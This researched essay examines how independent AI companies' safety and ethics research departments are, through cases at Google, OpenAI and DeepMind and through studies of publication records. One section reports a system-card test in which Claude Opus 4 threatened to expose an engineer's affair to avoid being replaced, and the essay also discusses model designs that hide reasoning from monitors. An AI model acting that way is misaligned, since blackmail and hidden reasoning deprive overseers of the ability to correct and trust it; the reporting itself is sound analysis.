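Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that its chatbot gives women worse medical advice than men. Her manager may tell her to study something else, or the product team may refuse to show her the chatbot's conversations. If she gets them and turns out to be right, a director may ignore her report, the lawyers may stop her paper, and her contract may forbid her to talk about any of it after she leaves.

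A research department's independence consists of five freedoms: to choose the question, to reach the data, to report the finding inside the company, to publish it, and to speak to outsiders, including after leaving the job. A company can allow some of these and refuse others. For example, it might let researchers publish anything but give them data only on last year's model, which limits their findings to that model.

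Outsiders mostly hear about restrictions on publishing and speaking, because researchers may complain when a paper is blocked and contracts can leak. They seldom hear about studies that were never started. VentureBeat noted in 2021 that critics accused Facebook of steering its AI ethics team away from subjects like misinformation, for fear that the research could hurt user growth. If the critics were right, Facebook had no need to block papers on those subjects. So a company with no history of blocking papers may be open to bad news, or it may steer its researchers away from sensitive subjects before they begin.

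### Secrets and embarrassments

Even a company that wants results will keep some training methods and ways around its safeguards secret, and it must also protect its users' private conversations. It will therefore review its researchers' papers and stop some of them. A company that wants to signal commitment will do so too, so the existence of a review is almost no evidence of why the department exists.

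It is useful to look at which findings a company blocks and whether its stated reason fits them. A reason fits if the company would also restrict a flattering paper that contained the same information. The restriction should also go no further than the reason requires. If a paper reveals a trade secret, for instance, the researchers can cut the secret and publish the rest.

| Freedom | A restriction with a good reason | A restriction that mainly protects the company's image |
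|---|---|---|
| To choose the question | The budget goes to the most dangerous risks | Nobody may study bias in the company's own products |
| To reach the data | Users' private conversations stay private | Researchers can test old models but not the one on sale |
| To report inside | Only a few people see the details of a weapons test | A manager asks researchers not to put a finding in writing |
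| To publish | The authors remove instructions for getting round a safeguard | The authors replace "dangers" with "risks" |
| To speak | Former staff may not reveal a model's design | Former staff may not criticise the company |

Edits made for legal reasons are harder to classify. A lawyer who removes a statement that a product may break privacy law is doing her job by protecting the company from a lawsuit, but she is also removing what the public would most like to know. Such an edit shows that the researchers lack the freedom to publish. It does not show that their department is a sham, because the company might still fix the product.

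### Google's language-model paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. Gebru was already well known for helping to show that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. That year she and five co-authors, three of them also at Google, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

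MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised a draft that it got from co-author Emily Bender, a linguist. Gebru and her colleagues worried that training large language models used too much energy, and that nobody could check the huge collections of training text for racist or sexist language. They thought the effort might be better spent on models trained on smaller, carefully chosen collections. They also warned that the models' fluent text could easily fool people.

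Google had a commercial interest in the paper's subject, since its search engine used a language model called BERT. But people who had seen the paper didn't expect a scandal. According to an account in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, Mitchell thought it would seem boring, and an outside academic found it "middle of the road". Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, was among the many people at the company who knew about it early.

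Gebru says Google ordered her not to publish the paper. Dean told staff that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research, including recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said the authors had given Google only a day to review it before submitting it to a conference.

Bender replied that the paper already had 128 references and that she was open to adding more. The draft did mention some work on reducing the models' size and measuring their bias, but argued that this work wasn't enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

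Dean later made a more specific objection. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), a Reuters report, quoted him telling a staff meeting that it was wrong to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures. Gebru defended the citation.

The authors could have corrected the figures and added references, and Google could have asked for more time to review the paper. Dean may have been right about the figures, and a day is very little time for a review, but problems that a revision could fix were rather poor reasons to order the authors not to publish. Mitchell said that her name also came off the paper because of a company order. The version that appeared online in January 2021 credited "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with no mention of Google.

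Google says it accepted Gebru's resignation in December 2020, while Gebru says it fired her. She had told Google that she would leave if it didn't meet certain conditions, and wanted to agree on a last day after her holiday. Google refused the conditions and ended her employment immediately, partly because of an email in which she accused the company of silencing marginalised voices.

The affair is slightly awkward for the cynical account as well. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter in support of Gebru, and a paper that Mitchell had expected to bore people became famous. A company concerned only with its image would have done better to publish it. (Cynics can reply that Google didn't foresee the row, and that most researchers would have withdrawn the paper quietly.)

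Google fired Mitchell the following February. It told Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021) that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. A source told Axios that she had been searching company correspondence for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts may be true, since many companies would fire a manager for moving such files whatever her purpose. Her case is mostly about the freedom to report problems inside the company, and she evidently didn't trust Google to handle them.

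### "Sensitive topics"

Reuters then found that Google had been restricting other papers too. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), the Reuters report as published in Insurance Journal, describes a new review on top of the usual check for trade secrets. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing any of dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Because the consultation came before the research, the policy affected what researchers could study as well as what they could publish.

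Reuters identified at least three papers that Google had asked researchers to change. One was about the systems that recommend content on services like YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they needn't hide from the real challenges. A draft raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version said the systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed all references to Google's products.

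Another paper showed that language models could repeat personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, later wrote to hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by Google's lawyers. He said the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had required the authors to delete references to Google's technology. Google denied trying to control the tone and said the paper had used some legal terms inaccurately.

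Google's reason fits some of these edits. The lawyers also removed the word "breach", which has a legal meaning that a computer scientist might get wrong. But the reason doesn't fit the edits to "concerns" and the name of a Google product, since neither is a legal term. Google did publish the paper, and readers could still learn from it that language models leak their training data. The edits made the discovery sound less alarming and made it harder to connect with Google.

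In February 2021 Dean admitted that the review "is and was confusing" and asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Another executive said that a questionnaire would assess each project's risks and that most papers wouldn't need extra vetting. Clearer rules would help researchers who didn't know what they could publish, but Google would still decide what was allowed. Reuters couldn't determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review, and nobody outside Google knows how many studies researchers dropped because of the review. In 2025 DeepMind tightened its own vetting of papers.

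Gebru told VentureBeat that researchers have "no real independence anywhere" and that she didn't think ethics work inside companies was possible without strong labour and whistleblower laws. But Mitchell still thought it was possible, partly because she didn't see ethics as always opposed to profit.

### OpenAI's economists

Economic research should need less secrecy than work on language models. A forecast of job losses won't help anyone build a weapon, and researchers can usually publish one without revealing how the company trains its models. The forecast could still be very unwelcome to a company that wants politicians to support its plans.

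OpenAI's economists used to belong to its AGI Readiness team, which the company disbanded in October 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI as capable as people.) Fortune (2024) reported that the economists would move elsewhere in the company. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned partly because of constraints on publishing, according to Obsolete.

In 2025, four people told WIRED that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two economic researchers leaving, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. When one of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI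 Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

OpenAI says it has only widened the team's scope. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, the company replied that it had hired a chief economist and expanded the research to cover how people use AI, its benefits and its effects on society. After Cunningham left, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI should act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes.

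This reply doesn't really answer the complaint, because a team can study more subjects while publishing less bad news about one of them. Kwon has a point that a company whose product may put people out of work should do more than describe the job losses, so it makes sense to add remedies to a paper. But a lack of remedies is a weak reason to hold the paper back, because anyone else trying to design them would need to know about the losses too.

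Suppose OpenAI's economists finished two studies using the same data and methods, one showing that AI made workers faster and the other that firms hired fewer beginners. If the company published the first within a month but was still reviewing the second a year later, neither secrecy nor quality would explain the difference. Someone inside the company could make this comparison, but an outsider would need a list of the studies the team had begun, or at least a description of one the company had held back.

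Researchers may also call it censorship when a company rejects a bad paper. Four sources and two departures make it less likely that the complaint came from one disappointed author, but WIRED's sources were anonymous. Executives may also have read the unpublished work. If they used it to plan for job losses, it had some influence even though the public never saw it.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

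On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had been arguing that people should be able to read an AI model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and researchers read it to catch misbehaviour. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper, written before they joined OpenAI, that urged companies to keep this reasoning readable. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI and several of its rivals.

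*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes the dismissals. In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

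Korbak dealt with outsiders as part of his job. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor. Korbak says he complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

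On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and Balesni says its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspect. The investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

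The three say they heard different reasons. Korbak says OpenAI cited the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he heard that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In Financial Express, Wang says the company fired her for getting into an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

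On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. In a reply the next day, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, OpenAI's research leaders said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. The leaders denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said, without giving details, that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter".

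OpenAI's reason fits the subject of the leak, because the design of a new model is a real commercial secret. Anthropic also excludes model designs from the information its staff should share with METR. Even a company devoted to safety would investigate such a leak and might well fire the person responsible.

It also seems unlikely that OpenAI fired the researchers simply for criticising it. Their letter says that nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed a July petition for an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Korbak had once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues causes a company much less trouble than pressing it to give outsiders more access or rule out a promising design.

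OpenAI's stated reasons explain the individual dismissals less well. Wiblin, a podcast host who wants more people to hold AI companies to account, argues that the reasons look like pretexts because they were weak and different for each person, yet OpenAI fired all three at the same hour. One investigation could turn up three different violations, but Wang's dismissal is especially hard to understand because an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with her access to the email account itself.

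OpenAI had already fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

The case is difficult because the commercial secret was also the safety concern. An employee who believes a new design is dangerous can hardly explain why to an outsider without revealing something about the design. A company could avoid this problem by letting staff disclose how much of a model's reasoning people can still read, but not how the model works. Balesni seems to have tried something similar when he removed company secrets from his proposal.

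Before they were fired, the three researchers could report concerns fairly freely inside the company, where Balesni could reach the chief scientist and a board member. The dismissals mainly affect the freedom to speak to outsiders. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to do so and afraid to raise safety concerns at all. A vague explanation makes this worse, because employees can't tell what to avoid. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi grants that OpenAI may have had legal reasons to keep quiet. He also points out that OpenAI's agreement with the letter proves little, because the company would have expressed support for the letter's requests whether or not it was sincere.

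The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop its outside auditors. It did not, and in November it signed agreements with four independent assessors. This is some evidence that the company still wanted outside scrutiny, but it doesn't show whether the researchers did anything to deserve dismissal.

### Lifetime silence at Google DeepMind

Later in October a dispute began over what researchers may say after they leave. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that her contract barred her for life from criticising the company. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just quit, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for whistleblowing, and that he had formally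 complained about it in September without result.

Current employees checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* relays a Washington Post report that dozens of employees discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji that read "1984". On 30 October a Google executive told staff the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left. A few days later a spokesperson said Google had recently removed the restriction on former employees from new hires' contracts.

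Google didn't change existing contracts, and new hires still can't disparage the company while they work there. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that staff want Google to delete the clause from current contracts too. Their request is reasonable, since an executive's assurance is easier to withdraw than a change to a contract. If Google never intends to use the clause, it would lose very little by deleting it.

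Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, such a clause can't prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of the law, a danger to health and safety or something similar. An engineer with evidence that a model was dangerous might well be protected, but one who simply thought that Google was moving too fast, or shouldn't work for armies, might not be.

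Few employees will want to test this in court. One told the Post that if Google can't enforce the clause, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". Google says staff can raise concerns through internal channels and that it has strict policies against retaliation, according to Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*. These measures might protect an employee who reports a problem internally, but they don't help a former researcher who wants to warn the public.

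Protecting secrets is a poor justification for the clause, because a confidentiality agreement already stops former staff from revealing a model's design. A ban on criticism also covers opinions about public information. But the clause is weak evidence about Google's safety department in particular, because it also bound people who objected to military work. Lawyers may have copied it from one contract to the next without considering safety research. Liguori and Kirsch ignored it, but we can't know how many others were afraid to.

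Google had some warning that this would cause trouble. In 2024, after the row over OpenAI's agreements with departing staff, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish people who made risks public after other channels had failed. About half signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' open letter calls for whistleblower protections* (2024). OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee. DeepMind didn't immediately comment.

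### Bad news the companies published themselves

AI companies do publish unflattering findings about models they are selling. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it also published a system card, a report on how it tested the model. It reported there that o3 made things up 33% of the time on an in-house test of facts about people, compared with 16% for an older model, o1.

A month later Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that another AI would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails suggested that the new AI shared its values.

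A cynic could call the blackmail story advertising, since it makes the model sound clever as well as dangerous. The figure for o3 is harder to explain that way, because making more things up makes a model less appealing to buyers. Neither California's law on frontier AI nor the European Union's code of practice was in force that spring, so these disclosures are better evidence of openness than similar ones from 2026. But both companies wrote their own system cards, and readers can't tell which results they left out. Both also published the bad news when they released a new model, while most attention was on what it could do.

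Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by writing the report themselves. Scripps News reported that METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August 2026, and the Journal credits that report with laying the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety. OpenAI had invited METR in, which a company that cared only about appearances would probably not have done, although some of the story was bound to come out because Hugging Face knew about the break-in. But OpenAI allowed only a limited inquiry. When it later tried having METR and Redwood staff assess its safety systems from inside the company, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

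## What the publication record shows

Several groups of researchers have counted what AI companies publish, because individual examples are easy to cherry-pick. Anyone can find a blocked paper or a frank system card that suits their view of the companies, but that is harder to do with a thousand papers.

The number of papers means little by itself. A company that wants to look responsible has good reason to publish a lot, since papers are public and fairly cheap to produce. A company that wants answers may publish very little, because its managers can read the findings internally. If a laboratory publishes twice as many safety papers as before, it may be doing twice as much research or just publishing more of what it does.

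The subjects of the papers are more revealing. A department kept for show should mostly write about things that can't hurt sales, while one kept for results should write about problems the company needs to solve. It would also help to know whether the products a paper criticizes were still on sale when it came out. A paper showing that a chatbot gives bad medical advice could drive customers away while the chatbot is on sale, but hardly any two years after it has been replaced. The main counts sort papers by subject and year but don't record which products were on sale at the time.

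Universities offer a useful comparison. If professors neglect a subject as much as companies do, commercial motives can't be the whole explanation.

### Most companies published little or nothing

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed et al., 2024) found that most AI companies did little or no research on responsible AI, meaning the critical study of AI's ethical, social and legal aspects. The companies' papers covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers did, and industry patents rarely built on responsible AI research.

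It is harder to explain why most companies published so little if, as the cynical account holds, their research was meant to signal commitment. A company that wanted answers about fairness might have kept them to itself, but one that wanted to look good should have published more. Perhaps nobody was paying attention to most of these companies' ethics. A firm that sells software to warehouses, for example, gains little from a reputation for ethics.

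*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) describes an earlier study that found less of a gap. Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,000 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences for terms about social impact and found no significant difference between companies and universities. Both studies could be right, because a researcher can mention society in the last paragraph of a paper on image recognition without studying social impact.

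Patents are also a poor measure of whether anyone used the research. An engineer who corrects an unbalanced data set after reading about bias has no reason to patent the correction, and a decision to drop a product doesn't produce a patent. The study dates from 2024, so it can't cover later publications.

### Whether the research follows the money

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The papers were about how to develop AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or be misused on a large scale. The researchers sorted them into 11 topics and considered whether work on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulation or make its products more useful.

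| Topic | Papers | Commercial incentive, as Delaney and colleagues saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Better training on human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, through better model design and hiring |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Lets customers use AI where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Governments increasingly require them |
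| Honest AI | 3 | Makes answers more reliable |
| Power-seeking by AI | 3 | Weak, and precautions might make AI less useful |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and safety rules |
| Safety by design | 2 | Weak, because any benefit is far off |
| Model organisms (small models built with a deliberate fault, for study) | 1 | Could alarm the public and create legal liability |
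| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Useful for agents, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Control of untrusted AI | 0 | Little publicity value |

The companies' output matches their incentives for the topics at the top and bottom of the table. They published the most papers on the technique that had made their chatbots sell, and only one on model organisms, a line of research that can give a lawyer evidence that a company knew about a danger.

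Two topics in between fit less well. Interpretability has little appeal for customers and uncertain commercial benefits, yet it accounts for nearly a quarter of the papers. Most of them came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do. Every company would like a model that made fewer things up, but the three companies published only three papers on honesty. They may have neglected the subject or found something too useful to share.

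Counting papers is generally a flawed way to test incentives, because the more a finding is worth to a company, the more reason the company has both to do the research and to keep the result secret.

It's also easy to think of an incentive that fits the count after seeing it. Delaney and colleagues say that a company might study interpretability because the law may soon require explanations of AI decisions, or avoid it because progress might bring such laws sooner. It would be fairer to have people rate the incentives before seeing the numbers. Delaney and colleagues did make some predictions. They expected companies to take up AI control research if outsiders showed that it was promising, which is roughly what happened after Redwood Research's work.

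The zeros can also reflect papers that the search missed. DeepMind had published work on how several AI systems cooperate, including a set of tests called Melting Pot, but the search left it out for reasons such as a title without the right keywords or a first author who worked elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues also corrected the study in September 2024, after an error in the code had left relevant papers out of the first version.

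If the cynical account is right, researchers should have the most freedom to study systems nobody has built yet. The table gives this little support. Power-seeking and safety by design, which are mostly about future systems, account for five of the 80 papers. Some of the work on human feedback is also about future systems, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, but that category also includes methods that companies were already using.

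### Harms after release

Delaney and colleagues left out research on AI already in use, where bad news would be most likely to cost a company money. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, included that research. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories.

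Many papers have authors from several institutions, so each institution was credited with a share of the paper. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half a paper for OpenAI. This resulted in totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. The companies therefore didn't neglect safety in general, but they concentrated on aligning and testing models, mostly before release. Universities had far more influence on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues say only academics now pay attention to that subject. This may be too strong, because their chart of paper counts omits categories with fewer than ten papers.

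They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risky uses and harms. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
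| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these subjects, but the universities they studied neglected several of them about as much. The gaps are clearest in medicine and misinformation, which companies studied less than half as often as universities did.

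Accuracy is the exception. Relative to their output, companies wrote about it twice as often as universities did. Companies lose customers when their models make up answers, whereas misinformation often harms people who aren't customers. So these departments seem to want results, but mainly the ones their customers will pay for.

The six company papers on behaviour include none on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, although Character.AI faced lawsuits over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Strauss and colleagues may have missed some such papers, because they searched for words like "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy" and wouldn't have found a paper about lonely users that used none of them. They also left out system cards, where OpenAI reported how often o3 made things up and Anthropic described the blackmail test, so their counts understate how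 much bad news the companies published.

### Other reasons for the gaps

Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect on commercial incentives and on what they call "x-risk" ideology, the belief that AI's gravest danger is a future catastrophe. If they are right about the ideology, some of the neglect is sincere, because researchers who think AI might kill everyone won't choose to study hiring software even if their managers would let them.

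Another reason is that research on people is slow and expensive. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The researchers agreed that studies of people were valuable, but many lacked the time, money or participants to do them. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less than the others did. Most of the sample worked at universities, so these findings help explain why universities have gaps too.

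A company with hundreds of millions of users has a weaker excuse for not publishing research on its product's effects, because outsiders often can't do that research themselves. OpenAI, for example, can see how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over a year, which a professor can't. Strauss and colleagues therefore want companies to give approved researchers access to records of how their systems behave in use, with legal protection for both sides.

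A company's research may also change because the whole field is changing. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted papers across the field, without separating out those from companies. Work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending or restricting them rose from 18% to 60%. Much of this change followed the spread of chatbots. A company safety team that now spends most of its time on attacks and safeguards may just be following the trend. Fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers, so companies that dropped the subject weren't following a general decline.

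### Who reads the papers

Other researchers use what the companies publish. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, the company papers had 119,845 citations, compared with 78,858 for more than twice as many university papers. Google DeepMind alone had 69,453. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

These papers are results in the sense that they change what others know. It would be odd to call a department a sham if much of the field builds on its work, though the department could still have no effect on its own company's products.

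Citation counts also reflect fame. Färber and Tampakis found that AI papers with company authors received significantly more citations and considerably more attention online. An earlier study they describe found that company and university papers in AI were of comparable scientific quality. The extra attention makes publishing more valuable both to companies that want publicity and to companies that want others to improve on their methods.

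A few famous papers can dominate a company's citation total. Strauss and colleagues found that their data seemed to be missing OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters.

### When a laboratory publishes less

There is some evidence that publication fell across the companies and universities between 2023 and 2024, and the fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite a report by Heikkilä and Morris that the laboratory might be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. They also note that DeepMind had changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Gemini. Its researchers may have had less time to write papers.

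DeepMind's tighter vetting of papers in 2025 makes any later trend in its publication count hard to interpret. Suppose a laboratory writes 100 papers a year and starts holding each one back for six months. It would publish about 50 in the first year and 100 in the next. The count would fall by half and then recover, even though the researchers had worked at the same pace throughout.

Vetting can also change the mix of published papers. Suppose the laboratory writes 100 papers on making models more capable and 20 on safety, then blocks half of the capability papers to protect its trade secrets. Safety papers rise from 17% to 29% of what it publishes, even though it did no additional safety research. If the reviewers instead blocked only the five most embarrassing safety papers, the total would hardly change, but readers would get a more favorable impression of the products.

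The published record doesn't show which papers the reviewers stop, so it can't establish whether the vetting protects secrets or the company's image. The count by Strauss and colleagues also ends in March 2025, so it misses most of the period under the new vetting.

### What measurable bias looks like

Medical researchers have gone beyond counting papers and compared the findings of company-funded studies with those of other studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, reviewed such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. It covered 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

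Lundh and colleagues concluded that studies paid for by the manufacturer report better efficacy and reach more favourable conclusions than other studies. The usual checks for a badly designed trial didn't explain the difference. Company-funded studies were also 17% less likely to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results (risk ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). Chance is an unlikely explanation, although this finding came from only six papers.

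More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders. Bias is one explanation, but a company may also be more willing to fund a trial alone when it is confident in the drug.

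Sponsorship doesn't always inflate results, however. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal experiments on statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. The studies without industry funding measured larger benefits, yet the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 industry-funded studies and only 21 of the 28 others. The risk ratio was 1.26, though the confidence interval, from 0.99 to 1.60, just includes no difference. Industry-funded researchers may therefore have been more enthusiastic about weaker results.

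### The same test for AI

Ahmed, Delaney, Strauss and their colleagues counted topics, citations and patents, but none of them tested whether company papers on AI safety reach more favorable conclusions about the company's products than independent papers do. The medical comparisons suggest what such a test would need.

Analyzing the publication record first requires a rule for deciding which papers are a company's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* marks a reference as industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for one. This rule is easy to apply, but it would count a professor's paper as independent even if Google had funded it. Medical trials can be classified much more clearly because most trial reports disclose who funded them.

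The papers would also have to be about the same question. Trials of a drug are often similar enough to combine, but two papers on jailbreaks may differ in their models, attacks and definitions of failure. A good place to start would be tests that both the maker and outsiders had run on the same version of a model. Raters who didn't know who had written each paper could then judge how favourable it was.

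It would help to include papers in which one company tests another's model. If OpenAI's researchers judged ChatGPT leniently and Claude harshly, loyalty to their employer would be a likely cause. If they judged both leniently, they might just have a higher opinion of AI than professors do.

Unpublished studies are the hardest to account for, because honest papers can still mislead if the company withheld the unflattering ones. Only a list of the company's studies, made before anyone knew the results, would show which were missing.

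Comparing each paper's conclusions with its results would be easier, because the company wouldn't have to provide anything. It might also reveal edits like the one Google's lawyers made when they changed "dangers" to "risks" without changing the experiments.

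## Whether the research changes products

A company can publish honest papers about its AI without changing its products. Nobody can directly measure a department's influence on those products, because nobody can see what the company would have made without the department.

The number of accepted recommendations is a poor measure of a safety team's effect on products. Suppose the team asks for ten changes to a chatbot and the product team makes eight. If the engineers had already planned six of those, the safety team is responsible for only two. The count can also be too low, because engineers who expect the safety team to object to a feature may never propose it.

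### How a finding reaches a product

Product engineers sometimes adopt a method that the researchers developed, as OpenAI's did when they trained its commercial models on human feedback. Outsiders can often trace this influence, because the method appears in a paper and then in a product. But engineers mostly adopt methods that help them, so they might have found something similar on their own a year later.

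Researchers also advise product teams. They may tell a team to drop a feature, for example, or to collect better data. They give most of this advice in meetings and internal documents, and outsiders seldom hear about it unless somebody leaks it or sues.

Delays from a release gate are easier to notice than advice, at least when the company announces them. A gate that never delays anything is harder to interpret. The reviewers may approve whatever they get, or product teams may fix their problems early because they know a review is coming.

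### What ethics staff say

Outsiders see little of this advice, so several groups of researchers have asked the people who give it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees generally found product teams friendly, and few people objected to ethics, but the teams had launch dates to meet.

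Few of the ethics workers could require a product team to do anything, so they had to persuade teams to accept their help. One, called Kate in the study, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Another, Dave, found out whose opinions counted on a team and made sure those people were present when he presented his results.

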